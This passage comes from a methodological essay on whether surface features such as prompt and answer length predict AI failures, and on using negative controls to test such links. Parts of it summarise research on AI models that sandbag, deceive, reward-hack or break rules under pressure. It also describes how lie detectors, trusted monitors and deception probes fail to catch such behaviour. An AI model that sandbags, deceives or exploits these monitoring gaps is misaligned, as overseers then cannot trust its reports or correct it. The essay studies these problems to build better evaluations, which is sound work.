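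Map-reduce had usually removed the multiple-choice options before the model answered the parts. Gringras restored them on 200 questions, which recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models but none for a fifth, Llama 4. Much of the damage therefore came from missing information. Removing the options changes the question itself, so this is different from a model relying on an irrelevant feature.

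The effect also varied by model. On questions about resisting a user's opinion, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

### Prompt length

Henselmans and Libert (2026), in *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, tested whether prompt length matters in a well-known scenario that puts a model under pressure to trade on inside information. They created 200 versions of the published prompt, with 50 in each of four length groups, and ran each version 100 times per model. The models followed different patterns:

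- Claude Sonnet 4 never broke the rules, whatever the length.
- LLaMA 2 broke them more often as prompts got longer.
- Claude Haiku 3 broke them most often near the original length and less often when the prompt was much shorter or longer.
- Llama 3.3 broke them more than 85% of the time with the original prompt but only 1% of the time with shorter ones.

Length would be a useful predictor of failure for LLaMA 2. For Claude Haiku 3, ranking prompts by length could give an AUROC near 0.5 even though length is clearly related to failure, because AUROC measures only whether failures tend to rise or fall with length.

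Henselmans and Libert suggest that some newer models were trained on the published prompt and became vulnerable to it. They didn't check the training data, and training on the scenario could just as well have made a model more likely to refuse. Any apparent effect of length may also be due to content, since a much shorter version of the prompt probably has to leave out some of the details that create the pressure.

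Wording is another possible explanation. *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), an earlier test of the same scenario, found that superficial changes moved three models from never breaking the rules to breaking them 70% to 88% of the time. Adding neutral sentences to a short prompt would better test the effect of length itself.

### Is a long answer a cause or a symptom?

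Unlike prompt length, answer length may be a symptom of failure. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) that models' wrong answers to mathematics and science problems tended to be longer than their correct ones. Answers cut off by the length limit were nearly always wrong, but the pattern also held for complete answers.

Hard questions could explain why longer answers are more often wrong, if they lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) interprets its results this way. Wrong answers were generally longer on reasoning tasks, but length wasn't clearly linked to accuracy on tasks that mainly involved interpreting images.

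Difficulty is only part of the explanation. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares answers to the same question and finds that length can still matter. On questions that a model sometimes got right, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as the average correct attempt, or slightly shorter, and fell when it was much shorter or longer. Length made little difference on very easy or very hard questions.

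Even this doesn't show that length causes errors. A model that makes a mistake may write more as it tries to correct it, which would make length a symptom of the error. Adding reasoning can also improve accuracy. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested two models by adding an instruction at the end of their reasoning to check everything again. Both then wrote more and became more accurate.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) proposes that the real problem is the share of steps that belong to failed attempts, not the length of the reasoning. Removing these steps improved accuracy, but it also shortened the reasoning, so this result alone fits either explanation.

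A better experiment would vary length and failed steps separately. Researchers could start with a long piece of reasoning that contains failed steps, make four versions of it, and have the model finish each version many times. The two explanations predict different results for the last two versions:

| Version of the reasoning | Accuracy if length causes errors | Accuracy if failed steps cause errors |
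|---|---|---|
| Long, with the failed steps | Low | Low |
| Short, without the failed steps | High | High |
| Long, with neutral text in place of the failed steps | Low | High |
| Short, with the failed steps kept and the rest condensed | High | Low |

Every version uses the same question, so difficulty can't explain a difference between them. The neutral text would have to read naturally, because strange filler could confuse the model and make length look harmful. The same design could test long hallucinated answers if invented statements replaced the failed steps.

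## Fifth view: a good predictor is useful whatever explains it

A developer deciding which answers a person should check doesn't need to know whether length causes errors or errors cause length. If long answers are wrong more often, checking them first finds more errors per hour. A feature like length won't help a reviewer, though, if it predicts only a grader's mistakes (mutual bias) or the quirks of one dataset instead of real failures.

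### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, explain when a decision needs only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dances cause rain. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, because umbrellas don't affect the weather. They divide the effect of an action into two parts:

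effect on payoff = direct effect, given the outcome + (effect of outcome on payoff × effect of action on outcome)

The first part requires a prediction of the outcome, and the second requires causal knowledge. For an umbrella, the second part is zero because carrying one doesn't affect whether it rains. Sending an answer to a reviewer is similar, because the review doesn't change whether the answer was false. Telling the model to write less is more like a rain dance, because it helps only if writing less prevents errors.

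Their medical example is hip and knee replacements, which are of little use to patients who die soon afterwards. Overall, 4.2% of patients died between one and 12 months after surgery, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. The prediction used 3,305 variables and didn't require working out which of them were causes.

For AI answers, a check is worthwhile when:

chance of failure × value of catching a failure > cost of a check

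If catching a failure is worth five times the cost of a check, reviewers should check any task with more than a 20% chance of failure. In the earlier example with 2,000 tasks, long prompts failed 36.5% of the time and short ones 8.5%. Reviewers should therefore check the long ones, even though length had no effect on failure.

Length is also easy to measure and understand, and people can use it without seeing a model's internals. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) compared the length of a model's reasoning with the confidence the model stated when asked. On average, the AUROCs of the two were within 0.02 to 0.03 of each other. Adding the two scores gave the best result in 110 of 120 comparisons on four large models, so a simple feature can be useful alongside a purpose-built score.

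### Combining length with the metric

In the 2,000-task example, length had an AUROC of 0.70 and the safety metric 0.65. The table shows what reviewers would find by using either or both, including how many failures they could expect if they had time for only 310 checks:

| Tasks to check | Number | Failures | Share that are failures | Failures in 310 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any task | 2,000 | 450 | 22.5% | 70 |
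| Long prompts | 1,000 | 365 | 36.5% | 113 |
| Flagged by the metric | 535 | 225 | 42% | 130 |
| Long and flagged by the metric | about 310 | about 183 | 59% | 183 |

Flagging tasks by length catches more failures overall, but flagging them by the metric leads to fewer wasted checks. A team with little time would do better with the metric, despite its lower AUROC, and better still by checking only the tasks flagged by both.

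Suppose a software update pads every prompt to the same length without affecting the model's behaviour. The AUROC of prompt length falls to 0.50 because every prompt ties, while the metric's AUROC stays at 0.65. If every prompt counts as long after the update, requiring both flags selects all 535 tasks that the metric flags, and the share of selected tasks that fail drops from 59% to 42%.

### Length as a warning sign on chest X-rays

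*HalluCXR* proposes using length in this way. The study showed 856 chest X-rays to six models and asked each model to describe the findings, say whether one named finding was present, and suggest diagnoses. A program compared the 15,408 answers with labels taken from radiologists' reports and counted invented or omitted findings as hallucinations.

Length alone had an AUROC of 0.782 across all models. The researchers also fitted logistic models, which predict the chance of failure from one or more features. One that used only length reached 0.843. Adding the AI model's stated confidence, the question type and the X-ray's complexity raised this to 0.858, so length seemed to capture most of the risk that these features could predict.

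The two results for length alone are hard to reconcile. A logistic model with one input rescales that input without changing the ranking, so its AUROC on the same answers should also be 0.782. The logistic models may have used only some of the answers, such as those that stated a confidence.

The best cut-off, 745 characters, caught 68.7% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the clean ones. But about 72% of all answers contained hallucinations, so about 47% of the answers below the cut-off did too. Length was a good reason to check an answer, but the short answers still needed checking.

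### What length reveals about the model and the question

Hallucination rates did not rise steadily with length:

| Length of answer | Share with hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Shortest fifth (55–173 characters) | 59.1% |
| Second fifth (173–413 characters) | 34.6% |
| Third fifth | 74.7% |
| Fourth fifth | 92.9% |
| Longest fifth (1,881 characters or more) | 97.3% |

The shortest answers did worse than the next group because many came from BiomedCLIP, a model that selects findings from a fixed list. Its descriptions averaged only 128 characters, but 79.1% contained hallucinations. Gemini 3 Flash's answers to yes-or-no questions averaged 187 characters, and only 20.8% contained hallucinations. BiomedCLIP's answers could make up as much as 83% of the shortest group, so a very short answer may indicate little more than which model wrote it.

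*U-Space* describes a similar effect on TriviaQA. Pooling three models produced a second peak in the distribution of reasoning lengths because the models' typical lengths differed.

Within individual models in *HalluCXR*, length's AUROC ranged from 0.712 to 0.908, so pooling the models probably understated its value. But pooling can also overstate it. On the diagnosis questions, length had an AUROC of 0.789 across models. Judging by the published rates, BiomedCLIP gave about two-thirds of the few clean answers to these questions, so flagging every answer from the other five models would have had an AUROC of about 0.77.

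The results for individual models have another problem, because they combine different types of question. Models gave short answers to yes-or-no questions and hallucinated less on them. For the three models whose AUROCs the researchers name, the next table compares length with a flag on every answer to the other two types of question, again calculated from the published rates:

| Model | Answer length | Flag based on question type |
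|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 0.908 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.898 | 0.91 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.881 | 0.85 |

The type of question alone could predict hallucinations about as well as the length of the answer. Among yes-or-no questions, length had an AUROC of 0.449 across models, slightly worse than guessing.

Length still works as a predictor on a mixed set of answers like this one, as a supporter of the fifth view could point out. But a hospital that uses one model for one type of question would not have a mixed set. The most relevant figure for that hospital would be length's AUROC for a single model answering a single type of question, which *HalluCXR* doesn't report.

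### When conditions change

An article from Stanford's business school notes that it doesn't much matter why a predictor works if the environment is stable. But length seems especially sensitive to changes in the task. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared confidence signals in eight models on one mathematics benchmark and four others. Length's AUROC was lower on the other benchmarks for every model, by 0.079 to 0.220. This was the largest drop of any signal in six models and nearly tied for the largest in the other two.

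Question format explains part of this. Length's AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, where harder problems lead to much longer answers, but from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions.

Purpose-built metrics can also fail in new conditions, as the probes that ranked lies backwards did. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis. In outside tests, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Instability is therefore a reason to test both kinds of predictor, though one may be more stable than the other. In six of Althoubi's eight models, a score based on the probability of the model's text did better on the other benchmarks.

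A predictor with a high AUROC may not improve a decision either. Althoubi used length and other signals to weight votes among eight answers to the same question. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a simple majority vote. Choosing between answers differs from choosing which to check, but the result is a good reason to test a warning on the decision it is meant to improve.

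### When training changes the length

Developers often train models to write less because long answers cost more. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) trained two small reasoning models to prefer the shorter of two answers, whether or not it was correct. Answers became about 30% to 60% shorter, while accuracy stayed roughly the same.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, wrong answers shrank much more than correct ones, which narrows the gap that makes length a useful warning. On the harder MATH benchmark, both shrank by similar proportions, so length might still rank answers well, but a fixed cut-off could stop working. Before this training, one model's wrong answers on MATH averaged 6,106 tokens and its correct ones 2,460. If both averages halved, a cut-off of 4,000 tokens would be above both instead of between them.

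Length can also change unintentionally. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model's average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training that rewarded it for satisfying a list of criteria. Longer answers tended to satisfy more of the criteria.

Answer length can still predict errors after training changes. GRPO, a common training method, has a flaw that encourages long wrong answers. Devic and colleagues compared it with a corrected version on a model with 7 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the difference in average length between wrong and correct answers was about 2,050 characters with GRPO and 310 with the correction. But length's average AUROC across ten datasets was almost the same, at 0.585 and 0.591. Both scores are weak, so the comparison shows only that the flaw doesn't fully explain the link between length and errors.

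A greater danger is that shortening answers removes the warning and makes the failures worse. Most models in *Phare* (2025), a safety benchmark, gave more misinformation when told to be concise. The researchers manually checked 50 verdicts from the judge that scored the answers with this instruction and 50 without it, and found three errors in each group. A bias toward long answers in the judge therefore probably doesn't explain the result.

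Shorter answers can help on other tasks. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that longer answers contained a smaller share of correct claims, mainly because the models ran out of facts they could state reliably.

Shorter answers may also become riskier below some length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares models trained with several methods of controlling length and finds that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length. If training pushed answers well below that length, the shortest ones could become the most likely to fail, and a flag on long answers would lead reviewers to check the wrong ones.

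Penalising length can also weaken other safeguards. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models with three kinds of length penalty. They tested how much a model's written reasoning helped other models predict its answers to similar questions. The reasoning became less helpful in 11 of 15 cases, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently, but in one case it became 65% shorter and more helpful. After training, the reasoning usually still revealed when a user's opinion or a misleading hint had influenced the answer, except in some cases where training had shortened it drastically.

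### Who gets flagged

A warning based on language affects some users more than others. Suppose that users send 10,000 requests in the least common languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, and that one in 1,000 is harmful. At the refusal rate they found, the model would fail to refuse five or six of the ten harmful requests. Flagging all 10,000 would catch those, but it would also mean checking 9,990 harmless requests. AUROC doesn't reflect this burden because it doesn't depend on how rare failures are.

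Similar concerns arise outside AI safety. Liu and colleagues describe how an Austrian tool for deciding which jobseekers to help raised concerns about gender and citizenship bias in its predictions.

Ignoring language isn't a good solution either, because the model's safeguards would stay weakest in the same languages. Developers could instead use language to adjust a safety metric's cut-off. For example, Aziz and colleagues' harmfulness score was lower for harmful prompts in most of those languages but remained informative, so a lower cut-off there could catch more harmful requests without flagging every speaker. Better safety training in those languages would address the problem more directly.

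### Finding the cause of a failure

A length warning can help developers find cases to study, even if it doesn't identify what to repair. Someone who examined the long answers in *HalluCXR* would soon notice that most came from open-ended questions. Switching from open-ended descriptions to yes-or-no questions lowered the hallucination rate by 18 to 75 percentage points, depending on the model.

Even that would not completely fix the problem. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT usually answered "yes", the correct answer to 79% of the questions. When the researchers weighted present and absent findings equally, the two models were right 52.7% and 50.0% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. The warning led to a change that reduced hallucinations, but the researchers had to examine the answers more closely to learn that these two models could barely tell whether a finding was present.

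### When a surface feature is a defensible warning

Developers can reasonably use a surface feature to choose answers for review if they keep measuring how often both flagged and unflagged answers fail. Reviewers normally see only flagged answers, so they also need to check a random sample of the unflagged ones. In the 2,000-task example, 100 randomly chosen short prompts should include eight or nine failures. Finding 20 would be strong evidence that the link between prompt length and failure had changed.

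Developers should also measure whether the checks reduce the failures that reach users, because a prediction helps only if somebody responds to it effectively. Liu and colleagues mention a system that predicts which school pupils in Wisconsin will drop out but seems to have had little or no effect on their success.

Nobody should train the model to avoid the warning, or reward staff for reducing the number of flags. If a developer shortens answers for another reason, such as cost, it should retest the old cut-off before anyone relies on it again.

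Finally, developers need to repeat the validation regularly, and whenever the model, the instructions or the users change. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* recommends continuous validation in medicine because predictions get worse as patients and treatments change. For AI answers, developers should test each model and type of question separately. Otherwise, a warning that only identifies the model or the question could be mistaken for a warning about the answer.

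## Does the link appear where the supposed cause is absent?

When a surface feature predicts failures better than a safety metric does, several explanations can fit the same AUROC. To tell them apart, researchers can repeat the analysis in a setting where the proposed cause can't operate but the suspected bias still can. If the feature still predicts the outcome there, something else must be responsible. Epidemiologists call this a negative control. Economists and political scientists use a closely related check, the placebo test, as *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* explains.

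The idea comes from the laboratory. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen brought it into wide use in epidemiology with *Negative controls: a tool for detecting confounding and bias in observational studies* (2010), which starts from three strategies that experimenters use. Suppose a biologist thinks that a protein in a blood sample kills bacteria:

- **Leave out the ingredient.** The biologist treats the bacteria with the same liquid but no blood.
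- **Inactivate the ingredient.** The biologist heats the sample to destroy the protein before using it.
- **Look for an effect the ingredient couldn't have.** The biologist tries the sample on bacteria that lack the molecule the protein attacks.

If the bacteria die in any of these tests, something else is killing them, perhaps a contaminated dish. The same thing may have killed them in the main experiment.

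### Influenza vaccines before the influenza season

An epidemiologist working from old medical records can't remove or inactivate a vaccine, but can check whether vaccination is linked to outcomes the vaccine couldn't have caused. Many studies had found that older people who got an influenza vaccine were much less likely to die during the influenza season. Either the vaccine was saving lives or healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated.

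*Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) tested this with eight years of records on 72,527 people aged 65 and over. The table gives relative risks, which are the risk for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people:

| Period | Death from any cause | Hospital stay for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Before the influenza season | 0.39 | 0.72 |
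| During the season | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| After the season | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Vaccinated people's risk of death was 61% lower before the influenza season, when the vaccine couldn't have prevented deaths because the virus wasn't circulating yet. The difference was smaller during the season. Lipsitch and colleagues point out that vaccinated people also seemed to be protected against injuries, which an influenza vaccine has no obvious way to prevent.

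The difference probably faded because people close to death in the autumn seldom got vaccinated. Many of them would have died within months, which left the two groups more alike.

The researchers concluded that this bias was large enough to explain the whole association during the season. This comparison therefore couldn't show whether the vaccine worked.

The control also showed that one correction had failed. When the researchers adjusted for the diagnoses in people's records, the apparent protection grew in every period, including the one before the season. In a later study, reported by the medical news outlet MDedge, researchers accounted for frail and sick patients instead. Without that adjustment, vaccinated people had a 40% lower risk of pneumonia in the weeks before the season. With it, their risk was essentially the same as that of unvaccinated people, which is good evidence that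 the adjustment removed most of the bias.

### Control outcomes and control exposures

A negative control outcome is an outcome that the supposed cause can't affect, such as a death before the influenza season. A negative control exposure is a substitute for the supposed cause that can't affect the real outcome. For example, someone who thinks long prompts cause failures could write two descriptions of each task and show the model only one. The length of the hidden description is the negative control exposure, because it can't affect the model.

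Both kinds of control must also be subject to the suspected bias. Lipsitch and colleagues call a control outcome U-comparable to the outcome of interest if the same unmeasured causes (U) link both outcomes to the exposure. Injuries meet this condition only partly. Frailty raises the risk of both falling and dying of influenza, but a weak heart may affect deaths much more than falls.

U-comparability concerns unmeasured causes, so researchers can't verify it from the data alone. They have to argue for it, but they rarely do. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 184 papers, of which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias of the main analysis, and 43.5% didn't specify which type of bias the control was meant to detect.

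Another approach uses many imperfect controls instead of one good one. An analyst might estimate the "effects" of 50 things that have no effect and see how far the estimates are from zero. If the estimate for the exposure being studied falls well within that spread, it is unconvincing. Bots and colleagues warn that this works poorly if the controls don't reflect the biases of the main analysis, and that it makes real effects easier to miss.

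### What each result means

If an association appears in the control, some bias is present. But the supposed cause may also have a real effect. For example, a vaccine could save some lives even if healthier people are more likely to get it.

The control itself may also be flawed. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2022), in *Negative controls*, explain that measurement errors, missing data or the way people entered the study can produce an association in the control, and these problems need not affect the main result in the same way. The supposed cause may also affect the control. For example, a feverish person might faint and break a hip, so an influenza vaccine could prevent a few injuries during flu season.

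If no association appears, a bias that the control shares is less likely, but it could still be there for several reasons:

- The sample may be too small to reveal it.
- Two biases may cancel out in the control but not in the main analysis.
- The control may not share the confounder that matters.
- A bias too small to notice in the control may be large in the main analysis.

Bots and colleagues therefore advise researchers to decide in advance what they will count as a null result.

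They also note that negative controls can be poor at detecting errors that hide effects. For example, if the failure labels contained random mistakes, a useless predictor would still have an AUROC of 0.5, so the control would look fine while a good safety metric appeared worse than it was. A positive control, in which researchers check whether their method finds an effect they know exists, is better at catching such errors.

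### A second model attempts the 2,000 tasks

In the earlier example with 2,000 tasks, the model failed on 36.5% of the tasks with long prompts and 8.5% of those with short ones, a gap of 28 percentage points. If we didn't know that difficulty was responsible, we could use a control outcome. We would write a short version of every task, give only these versions to a second model and record where it fails. Task difficulty can still affect the second model, but the length of the original prompts can't, because the model is never given them.

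Assume that the second model, like the first, fails on 40% of hard tasks and 5% of easy ones. Hard tasks make up 90% of those with long original prompts and 10% of those with short ones, so difficulty alone produces this gap:

(90% − 10%) × (40% − 5%) = 28 percentage points

The next table compares this control with two possible results for the first model:

| Outcome | Failures, long originals | Failures, short originals | Gap |
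|---|---|---|---|
| First model, if length has no effect | 36.5% | 8.5% | 28 points |
| First model, if long prompts add 10 points | 46.5% | 8.5% | 38 points |
| Control: second model on short versions | 36.5% | 8.5% | 28 points |

Subtracting the control's gap from the first model's gap correctly gives 0 if length has no effect and 10 if long prompts add 10 points.

The subtraction works only because difficulty affects both models equally. If the second model were stronger and failed on 20% of hard tasks and 2.5% of easy ones, its gap would be 14 points. Subtraction would then attribute 14 points to length when length adds nothing, and 24 when it adds 10. If the second model were weaker and failed on 60% of hard tasks and 5% of easy ones, its gap would be 44 points. Subtraction would then make long prompts appear to prevent failures when length had no effect.

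Penning de Vries and Groenwold call this assumption "bias equivalence" and consider it probably unrealistic in general. The vaccine study is a good example of how it can fail. Dividing the relative risk of death during the season by the one before it gives 0.56 ÷ 0.39 = 1.44, as if the vaccine had raised the risk of death by 44%. Using the period after the season instead gives 0.56 ÷ 0.74 = 0.76, a 24% reduction. The bias was changing over time, so neither period shows how large it was during the season. (Formal methods that use two controls can avoid the assumption, but they need others.)

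Suppose each of the 2,000 tasks also has a second description, which serves as a control exposure because the model does not receive it. This description is long for 90% of hard tasks and 10% of easy ones, and its length is otherwise unrelated to the prompt's length. Among tasks with long prompts, the first model would fail on 39.6% of those with long second descriptions and 22.5% of those with short ones. The descriptions could not have caused this 17-point gap, so it must come from the tasks themselves.

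This comparison has to use prompts of similar length. Tasks with long prompts tend to have long hidden descriptions too, so a real effect of prompt length could otherwise look like an effect of hidden length.

The number of tasks also matters. With 2,000 tasks, chance alone could easily move the difference between the two models' gaps by nearly 5 points in either direction. With 200, chance could move it by about 15 points, enough to hide a real 10-point effect.

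If the first model is still available, it's better to give it the short versions too, because researchers can then compare the model with itself and don't have to assume that the same tasks are hard for both models. The second model is most useful when researchers have only records of the first, perhaps because its developer has withdrawn it.

### A lie detector that recognised models

The same reasoning can test a safety metric. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied detectors for sandbagging in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. Such a detector turns an answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text. A classifier trained on honest and deceptive text then uses the embedding to decide whether the answer is deceptive.

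Lin and colleagues suspected that the classifier might recognise which model had written an answer. Their comparisons separate this possibility from real lie detection:

| Comparison | Differs in honesty? | Differs in model? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and honest answers from a mix of models | Yes | Yes | Caught 89% of deceptive answers |
| Honest answers from different models | No | Yes | Still told them apart with high accuracy |
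| Deceptive and honest answers from the same model | Yes | No | Caught 2% of deceptive answers |

The comparison between honest answers is the negative control because it contains no deception, though the models' writing styles can still differ. The detector succeeded there too, so it could separate answers without using anything related to deception.

That doesn't prove the detector used nothing else on the mixed answers. The same-model comparison is better evidence because it removes the difference between models and keeps the deception. The 95% interval for the 2% result runs from 0% to 8%, so the sharp drop was not a fluke of a small sample. However, the share of deceptive answers caught depends on the cut-off, so the detector might still have ranked deceptive answers slightly above honest ones.

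Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in trusted monitoring, where a model that developers trust rates how suspicious another model's answers are. The ratings did not separate wrong answers from suspicious ones, and suspicion correlated strongly with correctness (−0.66). Honest mistakes would be a good control, since they contain errors but no sandbagging.

Sandbagging seems to leave some trace in a model's answers. A method that checks whether a model behaves consistently across contexts caught 67% of cases and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones.

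### Deception probes and an actor's lines

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether deception probes raise false alarms when a model writes something untrue without trying to deceive anyone. They used two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research had built for Llama-3.3-70B. One was trained on a model instructed to complete facts honestly or deceptively (Instructed-Pairs), and the other on a model playing characters with a reason to lie (Roleplaying). Apollo reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for its probes, and *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* reproduced those figures exactly from Apollo's released scores.

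In the tests, the model made sarcastic remarks, played a game of giving only wrong answers, or spoke as an alien or a medieval peasant with limited knowledge. It also recited, paraphrased or translated lines that the Roleplaying dataset had labelled deceptive. Gupta and colleagues labelled every answer honest, so every flag counted as a false positive:

| Type of answer | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
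| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactual statements, recital | 87–100% for both probes |
| Medieval peasant | 96% for the Roleplaying probe, 4% for the Instructed-Pairs probe |
| Alien, paraphrase, translation | Below 36% for both probes |

They conclude that these probes respond to role-play, false statements or the topic of deception rather than to the intent to deceive. The high rates are strong evidence that the probes don't respond only to intent, but the low rates are harder to interpret.

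In the published alien example, the model correctly says that Russia is the largest country. If most of the alien answers were true, they would be a poor test of whether the probes respond to falsehood. In the paraphrase and translation examples, the model surrounds the deceptive line with neutral remarks such as "Here's a paraphrased version of the response". Gupta and colleagues averaged the probes' scores over all the words, so these remarks may have diluted a response to the deceptive line. Scoring only the translated or paraphrased line would help show whether they did.

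The Instructed-Pairs probe was also trained on unfinished statements but tested on complete answers, which might explain some of its false alarms. Gupta and colleagues say their findings may not apply to other probes, training data or models.

### How the probes' authors might reply

Bilal Chughtai, who helped develop the probes, later addressed some of these issues in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025). Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to make someone believe something false in order to achieve something. They argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest in this sense.

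A defender of the probes could therefore question the labels in the control. In one recital test, the model plays an actor rehearsing the part of a student who gives a teacher a false excuse: "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." The test labels this line honest, but the Roleplaying dataset labels such a line deceptive when the model simply plays the student. Nobody is really deceived in either case. If the two cases differ so little, we shouldn't expect a probe to learn the difference.

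This is a good defence of the probe as engineering, but not of calling it a detector of deceptive intent. If the Roleplaying answers contain no clear intent to deceive, a high AUROC on them can't show that the probe detects such intent.

Another reply is that the probes detect statements the model knows to be false. An alarm about a sarcastic remark would then be correct, and the detector could still be useful. Smith and colleagues discuss this narrower aim as a possible way around the problem of intent. But it would leave a serious gap, because a model can also mislead by leaving things out, as in many of the spontaneous lies that the detector in Hollinsworth and colleagues' study missed.

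Another possible defense is that the false-alarm rate in ordinary use matters more than the rate for sarcasm and acting. This is reasonable for a tool that monitors a coding assistant, but less so for a general chatbot, whose users often ask for fiction and jokes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already acknowledged that their probes might respond to the topic of deception.

The dispute shows why negative controls are harder to build for deception than for vaccines. Researchers know when the influenza season starts, but they can't directly observe whether a model intends to deceive. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, for example, may just be reacting to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues suggest changing what a model believes about its situation and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

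### Other controls in AI research

Gupta and colleagues call their own tests "stress tests", although they recommend negative controls to other researchers. Those tests and Lin and colleagues' "honest-vs-honest baselines" both fit the definition of a negative control. *Did you lie?* (2026) also ran one, asking both ordinary models and models known to sandbag a set of yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B gave false positives on three of 11 questions, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so on six. The larger model wrongly agreed, for example, that it was trained to imitate a weaker AI.

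An admission of sandbagging is therefore weak evidence. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which examines false positives in AI-assisted science, explains how to measure this:

strength of evidence = chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result in the negative control

If a model that really sandbags admitted it on nine of the 11 questions, it would be three times as likely as Llama-3.3-70B to say yes to a randomly chosen question, but only 1.5 times as likely as Llama-3.1-8B. Its admissions would be much more convincing if the ordinary models had never said yes.

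Some researchers do use the name "negative control", particularly in studies of contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. *Excess Separability* (2026) looks for signs of contamination in a model's internal activations. Its negative control used text from the Pile, a large training collection that the tested models had seen only about once. Earlier research suggested that this was too little to leave a detectable trace, and all four control tests gave null results.

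In a separate check on the WikiMIA dataset, a classifier with no access to the model told apart the two sets of text being compared with a balanced accuracy of about 86%, where guessing would give 50%. Because this revealed a shortcut in the dataset, the researchers declined to give a verdict on contamination for it. On the Pile texts, the same classifier did no better than guessing.

The null results show that the method didn't raise false alarms on the Pile, but a method that never detects anything would also pass. *CleanScore* (2026) addresses this with a positive control. It trained small models on unrelated instructions, on arithmetic practice that shared no questions with the test, or on the same practice plus some of the test questions. Comparing the last two groups separates the effect of seeing the questions from the benefit of practising arithmetic.

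Exposure to the exact questions raised the measured signal in both model families, although the researchers base their claim of detection on only one. Exposure to paraphrased questions did not raise the signal in either family, so a null result from this audit would be weak evidence that a model had not seen paraphrases.

### Choosing a control for length, language or formatting

A good control removes the proposed cause and keeps the suspected bias, so the choice depends on which mistake a researcher is worried about:

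| Surface feature | Control | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | Failures on a short version of the same task, grouped by the original prompt's length | Blaming length for the difficulty of the task |
| Answer length | Correct answers with harmless repetition added | Treating a grader's dislike of long answers as real failures |
| Language | The same prompt run again in the same language | Treating random variation as an effect of language |
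| Language | Harmless requests translated in the same way | Treating general trouble with a language as a safety problem |
| Formatting | A different edit of similar size, with no connection to the suspected format | Crediting one format with an effect that any edit would have |
| Any feature chosen from a long list | The whole analysis repeated with shuffled failure labels | Choosing a feature that won by luck |

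A test for the effect of language should include a repeated run in the same language that differs from the original only by chance. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) measures whether AI agents that use tools follow the same policy in different languages. Even within one language, two runs agreed only 0.63 to 0.80 on its scale, where 1 is perfect agreement. A researcher who expected perfect agreement would have blamed language for ordinary randomness. Reusing an existing run with a different length limit also understated the estimated effect of language, which rose from 0.0625 to 0.0861 when the limits matched.

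Added text needs checking too, because it may not be as irrelevant as it looks. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) studies whether models benefit from the knowledge in a block of reference text or only from words it shares with the answer. Its negative controls include the same block with its sentences shuffled, the block with key names masked, and a well-formed block written for a different question. This last block sometimes contained correct answers by coincidence, so the researchers measured how often. The control phrases in Feng and colleagues' test of guard models served a similar purpose.

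Shuffling the failure labels breaks any real link between a feature and failure. *Phantom Evidence* stresses that a control must go through the whole analysis, including any step where researchers choose what to report. Suppose they test 20 useless features, unrelated to one another, on 100 failures and 100 non-failures and report the best. A single useless feature would have an average AUROC of 0.50, but the best of the 20 would average about 0.58. If the researchers shuffled the labels only after choosing the best feature, they would compare its score with 0.50 and could mistake luck for a real signal.

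## Can a hidden cause be removed with imperfect measures of it?

Negative controls can reveal a hidden cause, but they usually can't show how much of a result it explains. To find out, researchers often measure the suspected cause and adjust for it, then report that length predicts failure "even after controlling for difficulty". In the example with 2,000 tasks, adjustment gave the right answer because we knew which tasks were hard. In practice, researchers have only a rating of difficulty, and adjusting for a rating that is usually right can still leave most of the false effect in place.

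### Adjusting for a rating that is 80% accurate

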